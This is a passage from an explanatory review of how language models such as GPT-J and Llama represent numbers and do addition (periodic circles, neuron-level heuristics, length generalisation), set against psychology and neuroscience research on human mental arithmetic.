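Llama 3.1 8B was the best of the three models at addition and fitted the four steps least well. It represents input numbers on a helix, but replacing its last activation with a helix for the sum had a weaker effect than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark thought it might use additional methods because its MLP is of a different type. They noted that other researchers, who explain its arithmetic as a collection of small rules, had found neurons in a Llama 3 model unlike any in GPT-J.

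Llama's MLP layers are gated, so each neuron computes two weighted sums and multiplies them. Feucht and colleagues examined the 28 neurons that the model uses for sums, months, weekdays and hours. In the calendar and clock questions, about 17 of them take one factor from the starting point and the other from the number being added. For example, one neuron's first factor responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its second when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. The trigonometric identities require multiplying a quantity from one number by a quantity from the other, so these neurons are a plausible candidate for the operation missing from the account of GPT-J. In plain sums, however, all 28 neurons mix both numbers in both factors.

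Each neuron contributes a small arrow on the circle for its own period, and the arrows for one period add up to a longer arrow that points at the answer. When the model works out the time four hours after 18:00, the period-10 neurons together point at 2 and the period-2 neurons point at "even", which matches the correct answer, 22. Switching off all 28 neurons cut the model's accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%. Switching off only the two period-2 neurons moved some probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. Deleting the T = 2 column from the score table likewise brings the scores for 94 and 96 much closer to the score for 95.

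Here the short periods are found in MLP neurons. GPT-2-XL handled remainders mainly in its attention layers, so this arrangement doesn't seem to be general.

The circles also explain an odd side effect. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, 114 became more likely as well as the expected 14. These numbers differ by 100, so they share the same point on every circle with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Feucht and colleagues suggest that representing hundreds is never necessary for months.

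### Where the waves come from

Models from different companies represent numbers in very similar ways. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The same 63 frequencies were the strongest in all eight. They could also read a number's value from a model's activations in everyday text, such as recipes and medical writing, with over 90% accuracy in most cases. One exception to the similarity is OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little of the usual pattern, according to *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025).

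Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed in *Convergent Evolution* that part of the similarity between models comes from how often each number appears in the training text, which doesn't require the models to have all discovered the same useful method. They used the Fourier transform, which measures how strongly each period is present in a series of numbers. A period that stands out appears as a spike. They found spikes at 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and also in GloVe and FastText, two older systems that only assign embeddings to words. The same spikes appeared without any model when they counted how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in the training text. People presumably write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than their neighbours, and that alone makes the counts rise at regular intervals.

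A spike therefore doesn't show that a model can use its embeddings to tell last digits apart. To test this, Fu and colleagues trained several networks on the same ten billion tokens of text. They tried to sort each network's embeddings by last digit with a linear probe, a simple classifier that can only draw flat boundaries. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, scored about 0 despite having a larger spike at period 10.

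Their theorem explains how this can happen. If embeddings have no spike at a given period, a linear probe cannot sort them by that remainder. But a spike of any size is compatible with a probe that does hardly better than chance. The proof uses a construction that is easy to follow with numbers. Place every number from 0 to 999 on a line at

position = 5 × last digit + B × the remaining digits

where "the remaining digits" means 3 for 36 and 41 for 417. If B is 0.03, then 36 is at 30.09 and 96 at 30.27, while 37 is at 35.09. The numbers form ten tidy clusters, one for each last digit, and nine cuts separate them perfectly. If B is 50, then 36 is at 180, 37 at 185 and 46 at 230. Now the numbers lie in their usual order and the last digits run from 0 to 9 over and over again. Ten intervals, each assigned a single digit, can classify at most 10.9% of the numbers correctly.

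The spike is the same size in both cases. It depends on the distance between the average positions of numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 7, which is always 5. How widely the numbers within each group are scattered doesn't affect it. In the LSTM, the scatter is much larger than the differences between the averages.

Four of these researchers also wrote the 2024 study of GPT-2-XL, which they cite, along with the study by Nanda and colleagues, as an example of reading too much into spikes. Their criticism applies to conclusions drawn from the spectrum alone, but both studies also removed waves and found that performance collapsed. Removing a mere trace of how often people write certain numbers would not have that effect.

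To find out what gives a transformer its usable circles, Fu and colleagues altered the training text. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random, keeping the overall frequencies the same, the spikes remained but the probe did no better than chance. When they kept sequences of numbers intact but moved them into unrelated texts, the probe scored 29 on last digits. It scored 45 when they kept the original text but let the network see at most one number at a time. So the transformer learns which numbers are alike from both the words and the numbers around them. They then trained two of the models on long addition, and the one that had seen the original text learned much faster than the one that had seen random numbers.

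Training only on addition can also produce circles, but only under some conditions. When Fu and colleagues trained new transformers this way on nine-digit numbers, which take up three tokens each, the models developed clean circles. Each token in the answer covers three digits, so the model has to find a remainder after division by 1,000. With numbers short enough to fit in one token, the model doesn't need to compute remainders, and the representation varied with the training procedure and the random starting point. This fits an earlier result. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on single-token sums, it developed no such waves and reached only 94.4% accuracy. A smaller GPT-2 reached just 54% from scratch, but 100% when they gave it embeddings from a model already trained on ordinary text.

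The periods come from human notation. When Fu and colleagues trained models to add in base 15, the circles had periods of 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. In base 16, no usable circles appeared. Their explanation is that the remainders after division by 2 and 5 together determine a decimal digit, and the remainders for 3 and 5 determine a base-15 digit, but no smaller factors of 16 determine a base-16 digit in this way.

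This makes it harder to call the method non-human. The periods come from the decimal system, which people invented, and part of the pattern reflects which numbers people prefer to write. The last digit of a written number also already gives its position on a circle of ten. But adding with cosines is nothing like the carrying method that children learn at school, and decimal numerals have no separate mark for a number's remainder after division by 5.

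Larger models also represent remainders that have no special role in decimal notation. On the scale from 0 to 100, the embeddings of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, score 84 for remainders after division by 7, where most smaller models are at chance. Llama 3 8B scores almost 100 for division by 3. Arora and colleagues searched its close relative, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for neurons that track the remainder after division by 3 in a sum. They found almost nothing above chance, which suggests that a model may place numbers on a circle without using that circle to add.

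## Does a model have one method for arithmetic or many small rules?

The work on circles and helices describes addition as one procedure, in which the model represents two numbers, combines them and reads off the answer. The year before the helix study, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied some of the same models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they argued that a language model does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure. The bag is a large collection of simple rules that each help with some problems but can't solve any problem alone. For addition, the two accounts may largely describe the same neurons at different levels, even though they seem incompatible.

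### A few hundred neurons per layer

Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =", covering all four basic operations, with numbers that each fit in one token. Using activation patching, they found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLP layers in the second half of the network then compute the answer.

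To check that they had found the right circuit, the team replaced the activations of everything outside it with averages. The circuit scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 is the intact model and 0 is a model with every part averaged out. The score measures how strongly the model favours the correct answer, only on problems it could already solve, so it doesn't mean that the circuit explains 96% of everything the model does with numbers.

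About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these MLP layers were enough to keep the score high. The team described each neuron by the condition that activates it and the tokens whose scores it raises. One neuron in layer 24 of the smaller Llama model is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits or two equal numbers. Some respond to only one of the two numbers and pass information to later layers without favouring any particular answer.

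A program compared the problems that most activated each neuron with the problems each rule should cover, and gave the neuron a rule's label if the overlap was above 60%. By this standard, 91% of the top neurons for each operation follow at least one rule. The threshold is lenient, since a neuron can pass it and still miss many of the problems its rule covers. The researchers also wrote the list of rules themselves after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that this builds in human ideas of what a rule is.

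### How weak rules produce 158

The table below shows how such rules could solve 226 − 68. The range from 150 to 180 comes from the layer-24 neuron. The other three rules are invented examples of types that the team found. Each candidate gets one point for every rule it satisfies.

| Candidate | 150 to 180 | 140 to 160 | Even | Remainder 3 after division by 5 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
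| 156 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 153 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 258 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each rule alone leaves many possible answers, but only 158 satisfies all four. Without the rule for even numbers, 158 and 153 would tie. In the model, many more neurons contribute, and their contributions differ in size.

The table doesn't show how a neuron can respond to the result before the model has produced it. The neuron's input contains information about 226 and 68, so if it is active only when the difference between the two operands is between 150 and 180, it has already taken part in a rough subtraction. The rules describe these partial results but not how the model calculates them.

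### Removing the rules

The team tested the rules by switching off all the neurons that shared a label. Accuracy usually fell more on problems that the rule covered than on others. But the average drop was only 29 points from a starting accuracy of 95%, as one would expect if several rules support each answer. In a second experiment, the team chose a problem, worked out which rules applied to it and switched off the neurons that fitted those rules best. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

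The team compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones and found that the relevant neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support on the problems the model got wrong. Some stayed inactive when their rule applied, and others raised the correct token's score too little. A shortage of rules doesn't seem to be the cause, because these problems had more relevant neurons on average. The difference in support was small, and it doesn't predict which wrong answer the model will give. The wave account is better at predicting specific errors, because it predicts errors of exactly ten, which GPT-J often makes.

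Pythia's developers published copies of the model from different stages of training, so the team could also see how the rules developed. The neurons in the final mechanism appeared gradually. At each earlier stage, the neurons that would remain in the final mechanism already provided, on average, 79% of the rules' combined effect. The team found no sign of an earlier, different method, but they could only check from step 23,000 of 143,000, when the model first became good at arithmetic.

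### When a rule is a slice of a wave

A neuron that follows a wave can look exactly like a neuron that follows a rule. Suppose that a neuron's input is

cos(360° × (n − 165) ÷ 100)

where n is the result. This wave peaks at 165 and has fallen to 0.59 at 150 and 180. If the neuron is active only when its input is at least that high, it will follow the rule "between 150 and 180", though it will also be active from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280. Remainders work the same way. A wave with a period of 5 that equals 1 when the remainder is 3 will equal 0.31 when the remainder is 2 or 4, and −0.81 when it is 0 or 1. A threshold of 0.5 turns it into the rule "remainder 3 after division by 5".

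Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this idea on the 4,587 neurons that matter most for addition in GPT-J, about 1% of the total. They described each neuron's input as a combination of straight lines and waves, then replaced the real values in the model with the values from these formulas. The model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real values. Waves can therefore describe most of what these neurons do, but the remaining quarter of the performance may depend on other kinds of rules.

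The 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B are better evidence that the accounts overlap. One neuron is active when an even number plus an odd number gives an odd result, and another only when two even numbers give an even one. These could be listed as two heuristics, but the neurons also push the model's activations in opposite directions along the same line, so together they set the sum's position on the circle with a period of 2. When the team switched off every other MLP neuron in their layer, accuracy on plain sums fell only from 95% to 86%. Most of the new errors involved two large numbers, which suggests that the 28 leave out some neurons with longer periods.

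*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) shows how a set of small rules can amount to one algorithm in small networks. It draws on the Chinese remainder theorem, which explains when a set of remainders identifies a number. For example, a number that is even and leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 must end in 8. In these networks, each neuron picks out a group of numbers that roughly fits one such condition, and only the correct answer fits all the conditions well.

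*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests a similar link in language models. It describes separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, and reports that some neurons in these circuits follow rules like those Nikankin and colleagues described, such as "the result is even". This would make the rules part of the digit circuits rather than an alternative to them, though the evidence comes from a small exploratory analysis.

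The overlap is less convincing for other operations. The helix describes GPT-J's numbers less well for multiplication and division, and Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to it. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock may be only one of several methods a model uses together.

### How to tell them apart

Most of the experiments that switch off neurons can't settle the dispute. If researchers switch off the neurons that respond to a remainder of 3, the model should do worse on problems with that remainder whether those neurons are independent rules or parts of a circle.

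A more informative test would be to rotate one circle. If the model uses a single method, turning its representation of the sum by two steps on the circle of ten should raise the last digit of every answer by 2 without changing the answer's rough size. If the model has only separate rules, the same rotation should work for some sums and fail for others.

Feucht and colleagues did something close to this. They found the directions for each circle using plain sums, then moved the activations along those directions in questions about months, weekdays and hours. For "four months after March", for instance, changing the internal sum from 7 to 6 should produce June instead of July. The predicted shift appeared in all three kinds of question, which is hard to explain with rules specific to particular inputs. But the researchers had to make the signal ten times its normal size, which they think may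 mean the circles alone can't fully override the model's later steps.

Researchers could also subtract the fitted waves from each neuron's input and test whether the remainder still helps the model add. A simpler check is to see whether a neuron for the range from 150 to 180 is also active between 250 and 280. If it isn't, a wave with a period of 100 can't fully explain its activity.

### From symbols to words and code

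A general method for adding should work whether the problem is written in symbols, words or code. Naganna and colleagues found neurons shared across all three formats that partly meet this standard. Copying these neurons' activations from a format in which the model had succeeded corrected 80–85% of failed multiplications and over 97% of failed additions and subtractions. Copying the activations of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

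Llama 3 8B's accuracy still depended heavily on the format. It solved 96.9% of multiplications written as code, 75.4% of those written in symbols and 65.3% of those written as word problems. Since the formats share neurons, much of the difference probably comes from how the model reads the problem and sets up the calculation.

The labels were less stable than the neurons. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons received exactly the same labels in all three formats, although the sets of labels overlapped considerably. Some of this variation is probably noise from the 60% threshold. The variation also suggests that a label such as "result range" only roughly describes what a neuron does, and that a more precise description could cover all three formats.

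Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) compared arithmetic with language in five models in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* For each task, they identified the circuit of connections that mattered most, then tested whether it could perform other tasks. The models used similar circuits to calculate 2 * 1 + 3 in numerals and in words, but a different circuit to spell out the expression without calculating it. The arithmetic circuits were also largely separate from those for language tasks, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". A model can therefore contain fairly specialised parts within a single stack of layers.

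People learn to work out 6 + 2 * 5 by multiplying first, but Kisako and colleagues found that the circuit for calculating such expressions could not reliably identify which part to calculate first. They suggest that the models may handle several terms at once, perhaps with heuristics. This is a hypothesis, and they used one method to find circuits and looked mainly at the first token of each answer.

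In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) studied how the numbers and the operator reach the place where the model calculates. In GPT-NeoX-20B, they swapped the output of individual attention layers between prompts that differed in one number or in the operator. Swapping the operator information at layer 14 reduced the probability of the correct answer by more than 30%. They concluded that attention in layers 12 to 19 delivers the inputs, which later MLP layers combine. For larger sums, the correct answer became a likely prediction only around layers 35 to 40 of 44.

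The same model solved at most 12% of problems with three numbers, such as 75 + 16 − 48. A person can solve these in two steps, but the model had to do both in one forward pass. In 62% of these problems, Baeumel and colleagues could detect no more than one of the numbers at the final position. Their method misses some information, because the model often solved two-number sums when they could detect only one number. Still, whether the model uses rules or waves, it can't add a number that never reaches that position.

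### Longer numbers

Addition follows the same rule for numbers of any length, so numbers longer than those in training are a simple test of how a model handles distribution shift, where inputs differ in kind from those seen in training. A model's values, like its arithmetic, might not carry over to new kinds of input.

A model that learned a bag of rules from short numbers should fail on long ones, because a rule for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a result in the billions. A model that uses waves could also fail, because circles with periods up to 100 determine only the last two digits, and the model needs some way to carry between tokens when a number takes up several. Failure on longer numbers would therefore be evidence against a model having learned the general column method, but it would not show whether the model uses rules or waves.

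Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* that models add almost perfectly when the numbers are no longer than those in their training data, but fail sharply on longer ones. They connect this with the philosopher Saul Kripke's puzzle about someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. That person's past answers fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Likewise, a perfect score on short sums can't show that a model has learned addition.

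*Close enough?* examined the errors small models make in multiplication. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the correct parity 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% for random errors, and its wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1%. This is further evidence that a model can handle size, parity and exact digits separately. The parity could come from a wave with a period of 2 or from a reliable set of rules for odd and even numbers. The effect was weaker in the other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models, which were much less accurate overall.

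Nikankin and colleagues note that their findings may not apply to models that process numbers one digit at a time. Column addition needs separate digits, but the models they studied represent 226 as a single token.

### Written steps and tools

Written reasoning lets a model split a long calculation into steps, but each step must still be small enough for a forward pass. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer model that learned to break 983 × 43 into products such as 900 × 40. It got the simple products and the zeros right, but failed when it had to add as many as nine numbers at once. It could add two numbers almost perfectly, so a format that kept a running total might have helped.

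Larger models can also make mistakes when following a long procedure. Barman and colleagues gave models an explicit rule for adding one column at a time and asked them to write down every step. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% on 5-digit numbers to 39% on 35-digit numbers, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 82% to zero. Some decline is expected because longer sums have more steps where an error can occur. If the risk of error were the same for each digit, 90% accuracy at 5 digits would become 0.9⁷, or about 48%, at 35 digits. Qwen's result is not far below that. The same calculation gives about 25% for Llama, so its complete failure needs another explanation. Even Qwen didn't always reach its correct answers by following the rule. At 5 digits, only 24 of its 90 correct sums had correct written steps.

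Multiplication is harder than addition because the number of single-digit products grows with the square of the number of digits. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that leading models in spring 2026 got more than half of multiplications right with numbers of up to 8 digits, but every model failed at 15. Long numbers were much less of a problem in addition. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that the product of the total number of digits and the number of non-zero digits strongly predicted accuracy. So difficulty depends on the amount of calculation required as well as the length of the numbers.

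Neural networks can also learn rules that work far beyond the range of their training examples. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) trained specialised models on the individual steps of arithmetic, using numbers of at most five digits. Some of them then correctly added 5,000-digit numbers, a task that can take about 50 million steps. Success depended on the training schedule. As in Kripke's problem, a model could match the training steps and still continue incorrectly.

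*Close enough?* notes that commercial models often use software for large calculations. The model then only has to choose the operation and copy the numbers correctly, and a conventional program does the arithmetic.

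## How do people add, and how different is the model's method?

People often add in their heads without carrying, even though a language model's addition is usually called non-human because it doesn't carry. Findings from psychology and neuroscience suggest that the model's method is fairly human in separating the rough size of a sum from its exact digits, but not in doing all the work in one parallel pass.

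### The methods people use

Lemaire and Brun, in *Age-Related Changes in Children's Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems*, gave 66 French schoolchildren 96 sums each and asked after every answer how they had reached it. The children used nine methods, the same nine that earlier research had found in adults. Applied to 36 + 59, they include:

- adding the units first: 6 + 9 = 15, 30 + 50 = 80, total 95
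- adding the tens first: 30 + 50 = 80, 6 + 9 = 15, total 95
- rounding one number up: 36 + 60 − 1
- moving units across: 35 + 60
- recalling the answer directly

French schools teach the units-first method in the first two grades. Third graders used it for 83% of the problems, and fifth graders for 46%. Only 13 of the 66 children used a single method throughout. The units-first method is therefore a better description of how recent learners add than of how older children add.

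Children could be wrong about how they got an answer, but Siegler describes a way to check in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*. Psychologists had long believed that first and second graders add by counting up from the larger number, solving 3 + 6 by thinking "6, 7, 8, 9". If so, the time taken should grow with the smaller number, and in averaged data it did. In a 1987 study, Siegler also asked the children how they got their answers. They reported five methods, and most children used at least three. They said they had counted up from the larger number on only 36% of trials.

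He then sorted the trials by the method the children reported. When they said they had counted up from the larger number, the size of the smaller number explained 86% of the variation in solution times. For each of the other reported methods, it explained less than 40%. The reports were therefore broadly accurate, but in a later experiment some children said they had counted from one when they had audibly started at the larger number.

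The averages blended several methods, which made them look like evidence for a single one. Researchers studying language models could make the same mistake. The patching results for the helix, for instance, are averages over many prompts, so a good average doesn't show that GPT-J handles every sum the same way.

People's methods vary even more when we include those with unusual training or difficulties. *Sequential Neural Processes in Abacus Mental Addition* (Ku, Hong and colleagues, 2012) describes an abacus expert who added eight-digit numbers mentally without error, apparently by visualising an abacus. *Impaired Arithmetic Fact Retrieval in an Adult with Developmental Dyscalculia* (Göbel, Terry and colleagues, 2022) describes a 19-year-old student with a severe and lasting difficulty with arithmetic. She relied on elaborate finger counting, even for multiplication, and was extremely slow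 but surprisingly accurate. Because people's methods vary this much, an unfamiliar method isn't enough to set a language model apart from them.

### The cost of a carry

People process tens and units partly separately, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with the size and last digit of an answer. In *Categorical and continuous*, Klein, Willmes and colleagues (2010) scanned 17 men as they solved 96 sums such as 27 + 48, and analysed data from 16 of them. The men pressed a button to choose between two answers shown below each sum, one of which was wrong by either 2 or 10. Both errors are even numbers, so the men couldn't spot the wrong answer by checking whether it was odd or even.

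Researchers already knew that people take longer and make more mistakes on sums with a carry. Klein and colleagues asked whether carrying is all-or-nothing or becomes harder as the digits get larger. Both 24 + 37 and 17 + 39 need a carry, for example, but the last digits add up to 11 in the first and 16 in the second. Using a regression, a statistical method that estimates the separate contribution of each factor, they found that response times rose by about 44 milliseconds for each extra unit in the sum of the last digits, and by about 120 milliseconds for each extra ten in the sum of the tens. Once the analysis included these effects, the need for a carry made no significant further difference.

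That doesn't rule out a separate carrying step, because most sums with large last digits need a carry. Functional MRI scans, which measure neural activity indirectly by tracking blood oxygen, showed some sign of both effects. Activity in the intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the top and back of the brain that responds to quantities, rose with the sum of the last digits. The need for a carry was associated with activity in the caudate nucleus, deep in the brain, and in Broca's area, a region involved in speech. Klein and colleagues suggest that Broca's area helps people keep the carry in mind.

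The scans are weaker evidence than the response times. Each scan covers thousands of small volumes of brain, some of which will appear active by chance. For these results, the team used a lenient threshold and did not correct for the number of tests. Broca's area also responded to the sum of the last digits, so the two effects are not fully separated by region.

The language models differ from people here. Claude 3.5 Haiku does not store a carry as it adds, and the errors in which GPT-J's answer was off by ten had no significant link to carrying.

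One result from the scanner does resemble Claude's addition. The men took about 240 milliseconds longer when the wrong answer was off by 10 than when it was off by 2. A person who knew the last digit exactly and the size only roughly would show this delay, but so would someone who added from the right and checked the last digit first.

### Round numbers as stepping stones

Neth and Payne (2025), in *Decade effects in mental addition*, studied how the decimal system affects people's speed. They showed 21 students lists of single digits, one at a time, and asked them to keep a running total in their heads. The average time for each addition depended on where the total stood in relation to the nearest round numbers:

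| Type of addition | Example | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from a round number | 10 + 5 | 0.64 s |
| Reaches a round number | 15 + 5 | 0.82 s |
| Stops short of the next round number | 15 + 4 | 0.94 s |
| Passes a round number | 15 + 6 | 1.30 s |

Additions like 15 + 5 were faster than those like 15 + 4, and the size of the numbers can't explain this, because larger numbers usually slow people down. Size may explain part of the advantage of starting from a round number, since those additions had smaller totals on average. Students also made fewer errors when the running total reached round numbers through additions like 15 + 5, with errors on 23.3% of lists where this never happened and 4.8% of lists where it happened twice.

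In a second experiment, the students saw two digits at a time and could add them in either order. With a running total of 15 and the digits 4 and 5, it helps to add the 5 first to reach 20, and then add the 4. The students were almost as fast when the helpful digit came second as when it came first, which suggests that they often changed the order. But reaching a round number saved no time when there was nothing left to add. Neth and Payne suggest that people aim for round numbers mainly because this makes the next step easier.

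Other ways of representing numbers also affect how people calculate. Neth and Payne cite research finding that Basque speakers, whose word for 35 means "twenty and fifteen", calculate 20 + 15 faster than 25 + 10, even when they read and type ordinary digits. In studies of Chinese abacus experts, researchers could explain the experts' mistakes as misplaced beads on an imagined abacus.

Decimal notation also shapes language models' circles, but unlike people, who find 20 a convenient place to pause between two steps, models do not pause there. On a model's circle of ten, 20 is at the same point as 10 and 30.

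A forward pass involves the same number of operations for 15 + 4 as for 15 + 6, so it has no equivalent of the students' response times. Researchers could instead look for a decade effect by comparing a language model's error rates on the four types of addition, or by checking how many layers it takes for the right answer to become the most likely one.

### How people come to know that 6 + 9 is 15

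Adults know many small sums by heart, and Siegler's computer simulation is one account of how they learn them. At first, the simulated child works out most answers by counting. Each time it gives an answer, right or wrong, the link between the problem and that answer becomes stronger. For 2 + 1, the link to 3 soon has nearly all the strength, while for 3 + 5 the strength is spread over several answers. If the simulation recalls an answer with a strong enough link, it gives that answer. Otherwise, it tries to recall again or counts. As accurate counting strengthens the links to correct answers, the simulation gradually comes to recall them instead of counting.

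A version for multiplication got 8 × 9 wrong on eight of its first ten attempts. By the end of training it was right 99% of the time, because its calculations had produced 72 more often than any other answer. People's early methods also seem to affect their later mistakes. A child who works out 8 × 4 by adding fours may add one four too few or too many and get 28 or 36. Children make the same kinds of error when they recall answers from memory, and so do adults under time pressure.

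Unlike the simulated child, a language model in pretraining doesn't build up its knowledge from its own answers. There is no sign so far that language models start with something like counting and later replace it, although the study of Pythia-6.9B couldn't check the earliest part of training. Children's progress from counting to recall is one of the clearest differences between them and language models.

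### Three codes for numbers

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene proposed the best-known theory of how the brain represents numbers in 1992. According to this triple-code model, which Dehaene (2002), in *Verbal and Nonverbal Representations of Numbers in the Human Brain*, sets out with the evidence for it, people use three representations:

- A digit code holds numbers as strings of digits. People use it for calculations with several digits and to tell odd from even. Dehaene places it in visual areas on both sides of the brain.
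- A verbal code holds numbers as words and gives access to facts learned by rote, such as "nine times nine, eighty-one". It depends on language areas in the left hemisphere.
- A magnitude code holds numbers by size, like points on a line. It depends on parietal areas on both sides, around the intraparietal sulcus. *The role of the intraparietal sulcus in numeracy* lists estimation and approximate calculation among its uses.

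A person can solve 4 + 2 in two ways. The words "four plus two" may trigger "six" from memory, or the person may combine the two quantities and then name the result.

When people judge whether a number is larger or smaller than 65, they respond more slowly to 59 than to 51, although the first digit is enough to answer in both cases. This is evidence for the magnitude code, because people seem to convert the whole number into a quantity before comparing it. So people treat digits separately for some purposes and as a single quantity for others.

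Brain damage can impair one code and spare another. Dehaene describes a patient with extensive damage to the left hemisphere who couldn't tell whether 2 + 2 was 3, 4 or 5, but knew it was smaller than 9. Another patient, with damage to the left parietal area, still knew that 2 + 2 is 4 and 3 × 3 is 9, but got 75% of simple subtractions wrong and placed 3 midway between 4 and 8. A third, with damage deeper in the left hemisphere, lost multiplication facts along with nursery rhymes and prayers, but could still compare numbers and do simple addition and subtraction.

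The first patient's difficulty looks much like the effect of reversing Claude 3.5 Haiku's lookup features for 6 plus 9. The exact answer disappeared, but a rough estimate seemed to remain. This similarity is probably the strongest one between human and model addition.

However, the parts of the two methods don't match one for one. A person who remembers six plus nine recalls the full sum, 15, whereas Claude's lookup features indicate only that the answer ends in 5. Either of Dehaene's two routes can also answer 4 + 2 on its own, while each of Claude's pathways supplies only part of the answer to 36 + 59.

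Larger studies support the division between exact and approximate number skills. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* (Duricy, Durisko and Fiez, 2025) tested 104 people who had survived strokes in the left hemisphere. As tests of exact skills, participants recognised and wrote numbers and chose the answers to sums. As a test of approximate skills, they saw two clouds of dots for three quarters of a second and judged which had more. The two kinds of skill depended on largely different brain areas. People with more severe language problems had worse exact skills, but not worse approximate skills.

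The cases of global aphasia show that exact arithmetic doesn't always depend on language. A stroke also often damages neighbouring regions together, which could account for part of the link between the two. The dot comparisons also don't test addition. *Cognitive and Neural Differences in Exact and Approximate Arithmetic* describes an earlier imaging study that is more relevant because it used single-digit sums. Exact addition produced more activity in a left frontal area and the angular gyrus, a parietal region linked to language, while approximate addition produced more in the intraparietal sulcus.

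The theory's claims about which brain areas are involved have weaker support than its distinction between kinds of knowledge. Göbel and colleagues review evidence that activity in the angular gyrus may reflect learning in general, since it also appears when people learn material other than number facts. They also cite a magnetic brain stimulation experiment in which the areas involved depended more on whether people recalled or calculated an answer than on whether they were multiplying or subtracting. Some of the conflicting results may therefore come from averaging over people who used different methods, the same problem that Siegler found in children's response times.

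### Recordings from inside the brain

Functional MRI is too slow to follow the steps of a calculation. Electrodes inside the brain can record activity on a scale of milliseconds, and surgeons sometimes implant them in people with epilepsy to plan treatment. In *Temporal order of activations and interactions during arithmetic calculations*, Kalinova, Kerkova and colleagues (2026) studied 20 such patients, who saw problems such as 8 − 3 + 2 one symbol at a time and then judged whether a proposed answer was right. The team compared 18 brain regions using 1,518 recording channels.

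After the first number, when there was nothing yet to calculate, activity peaked in visual areas and then in parietal areas. After the second and third numbers, the same sequence occurred, followed by activity in frontal areas. In some problems, the total crossed a multiple of ten at a known moment. For example, 45 + 6 + 3 passes 50 at the second number, and 45 + 3 + 6 passes it at the third. Only the intraparietal sulcus was significantly more active when the total crossed a multiple of ten, which fits Klein and colleagues' imaging result for larger last digits.

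The order is weak evidence that people and GPT-J share a method. It looks a little like the order in GPT-J, where attention layers deliver the numbers before MLP layers combine them, but any system has to take in numbers before it can add them. The task also imposed an order by showing one symbol at a time. Kalinova and colleagues compared calculation only with a resting period, so some of the activity may reflect attention or memory in general. In earlier recordings, harder problems affected other regions too.

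The recordings also suggest a difference between people and the model. Slow rhythms in visual and frontal areas began to synchronize within about 200 milliseconds of each number, before activity in the frontal areas rose. The team cites earlier work that found signals passing in both directions between parietal and visual areas. In the model's forward pass, a later layer cannot send a partial result back to an earlier one.

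Kutter, Boström and colleagues (2022), in *Neuronal codes for arithmetic rule processing in the human brain*, used electrodes to record 585 single neurons in nine patients as they added and subtracted small numbers. The neurons were in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. While the patients waited for the second number, about 5% of the neurons were selectively active for addition or for subtraction. These neurons responded in much the same way whether the instruction was a sign or a word.

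The team then trained a program to identify the operation from the neurons' activity. With neurons in the hippocampus, it was right about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A program trained on activity from one moment also worked at later moments, so the same neurons kept the information. This did not hold in the neighbouring parahippocampal cortex, because different neurons took over as the task went on. The University of Bonn compared this to a calculator whose plus key keeps moving.

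These neurons show which operation a person is about to perform, but not how the brain gets from 3 and 4 to 7, so they can't be compared directly with Claude's feature for 6 plus 9. An earlier study, *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers* (Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues, 2018), found separate groups of neurons for numerals and for numbers of dots. The neurons for dots also responded, more weakly, to nearby quantities, while those for numerals responded to each number as a distinct category. This is more evidence that the brain has separate codes for approximate and exact numbers, but it comes from recognising numbers, not adding them.

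### Grid cells and repeating codes

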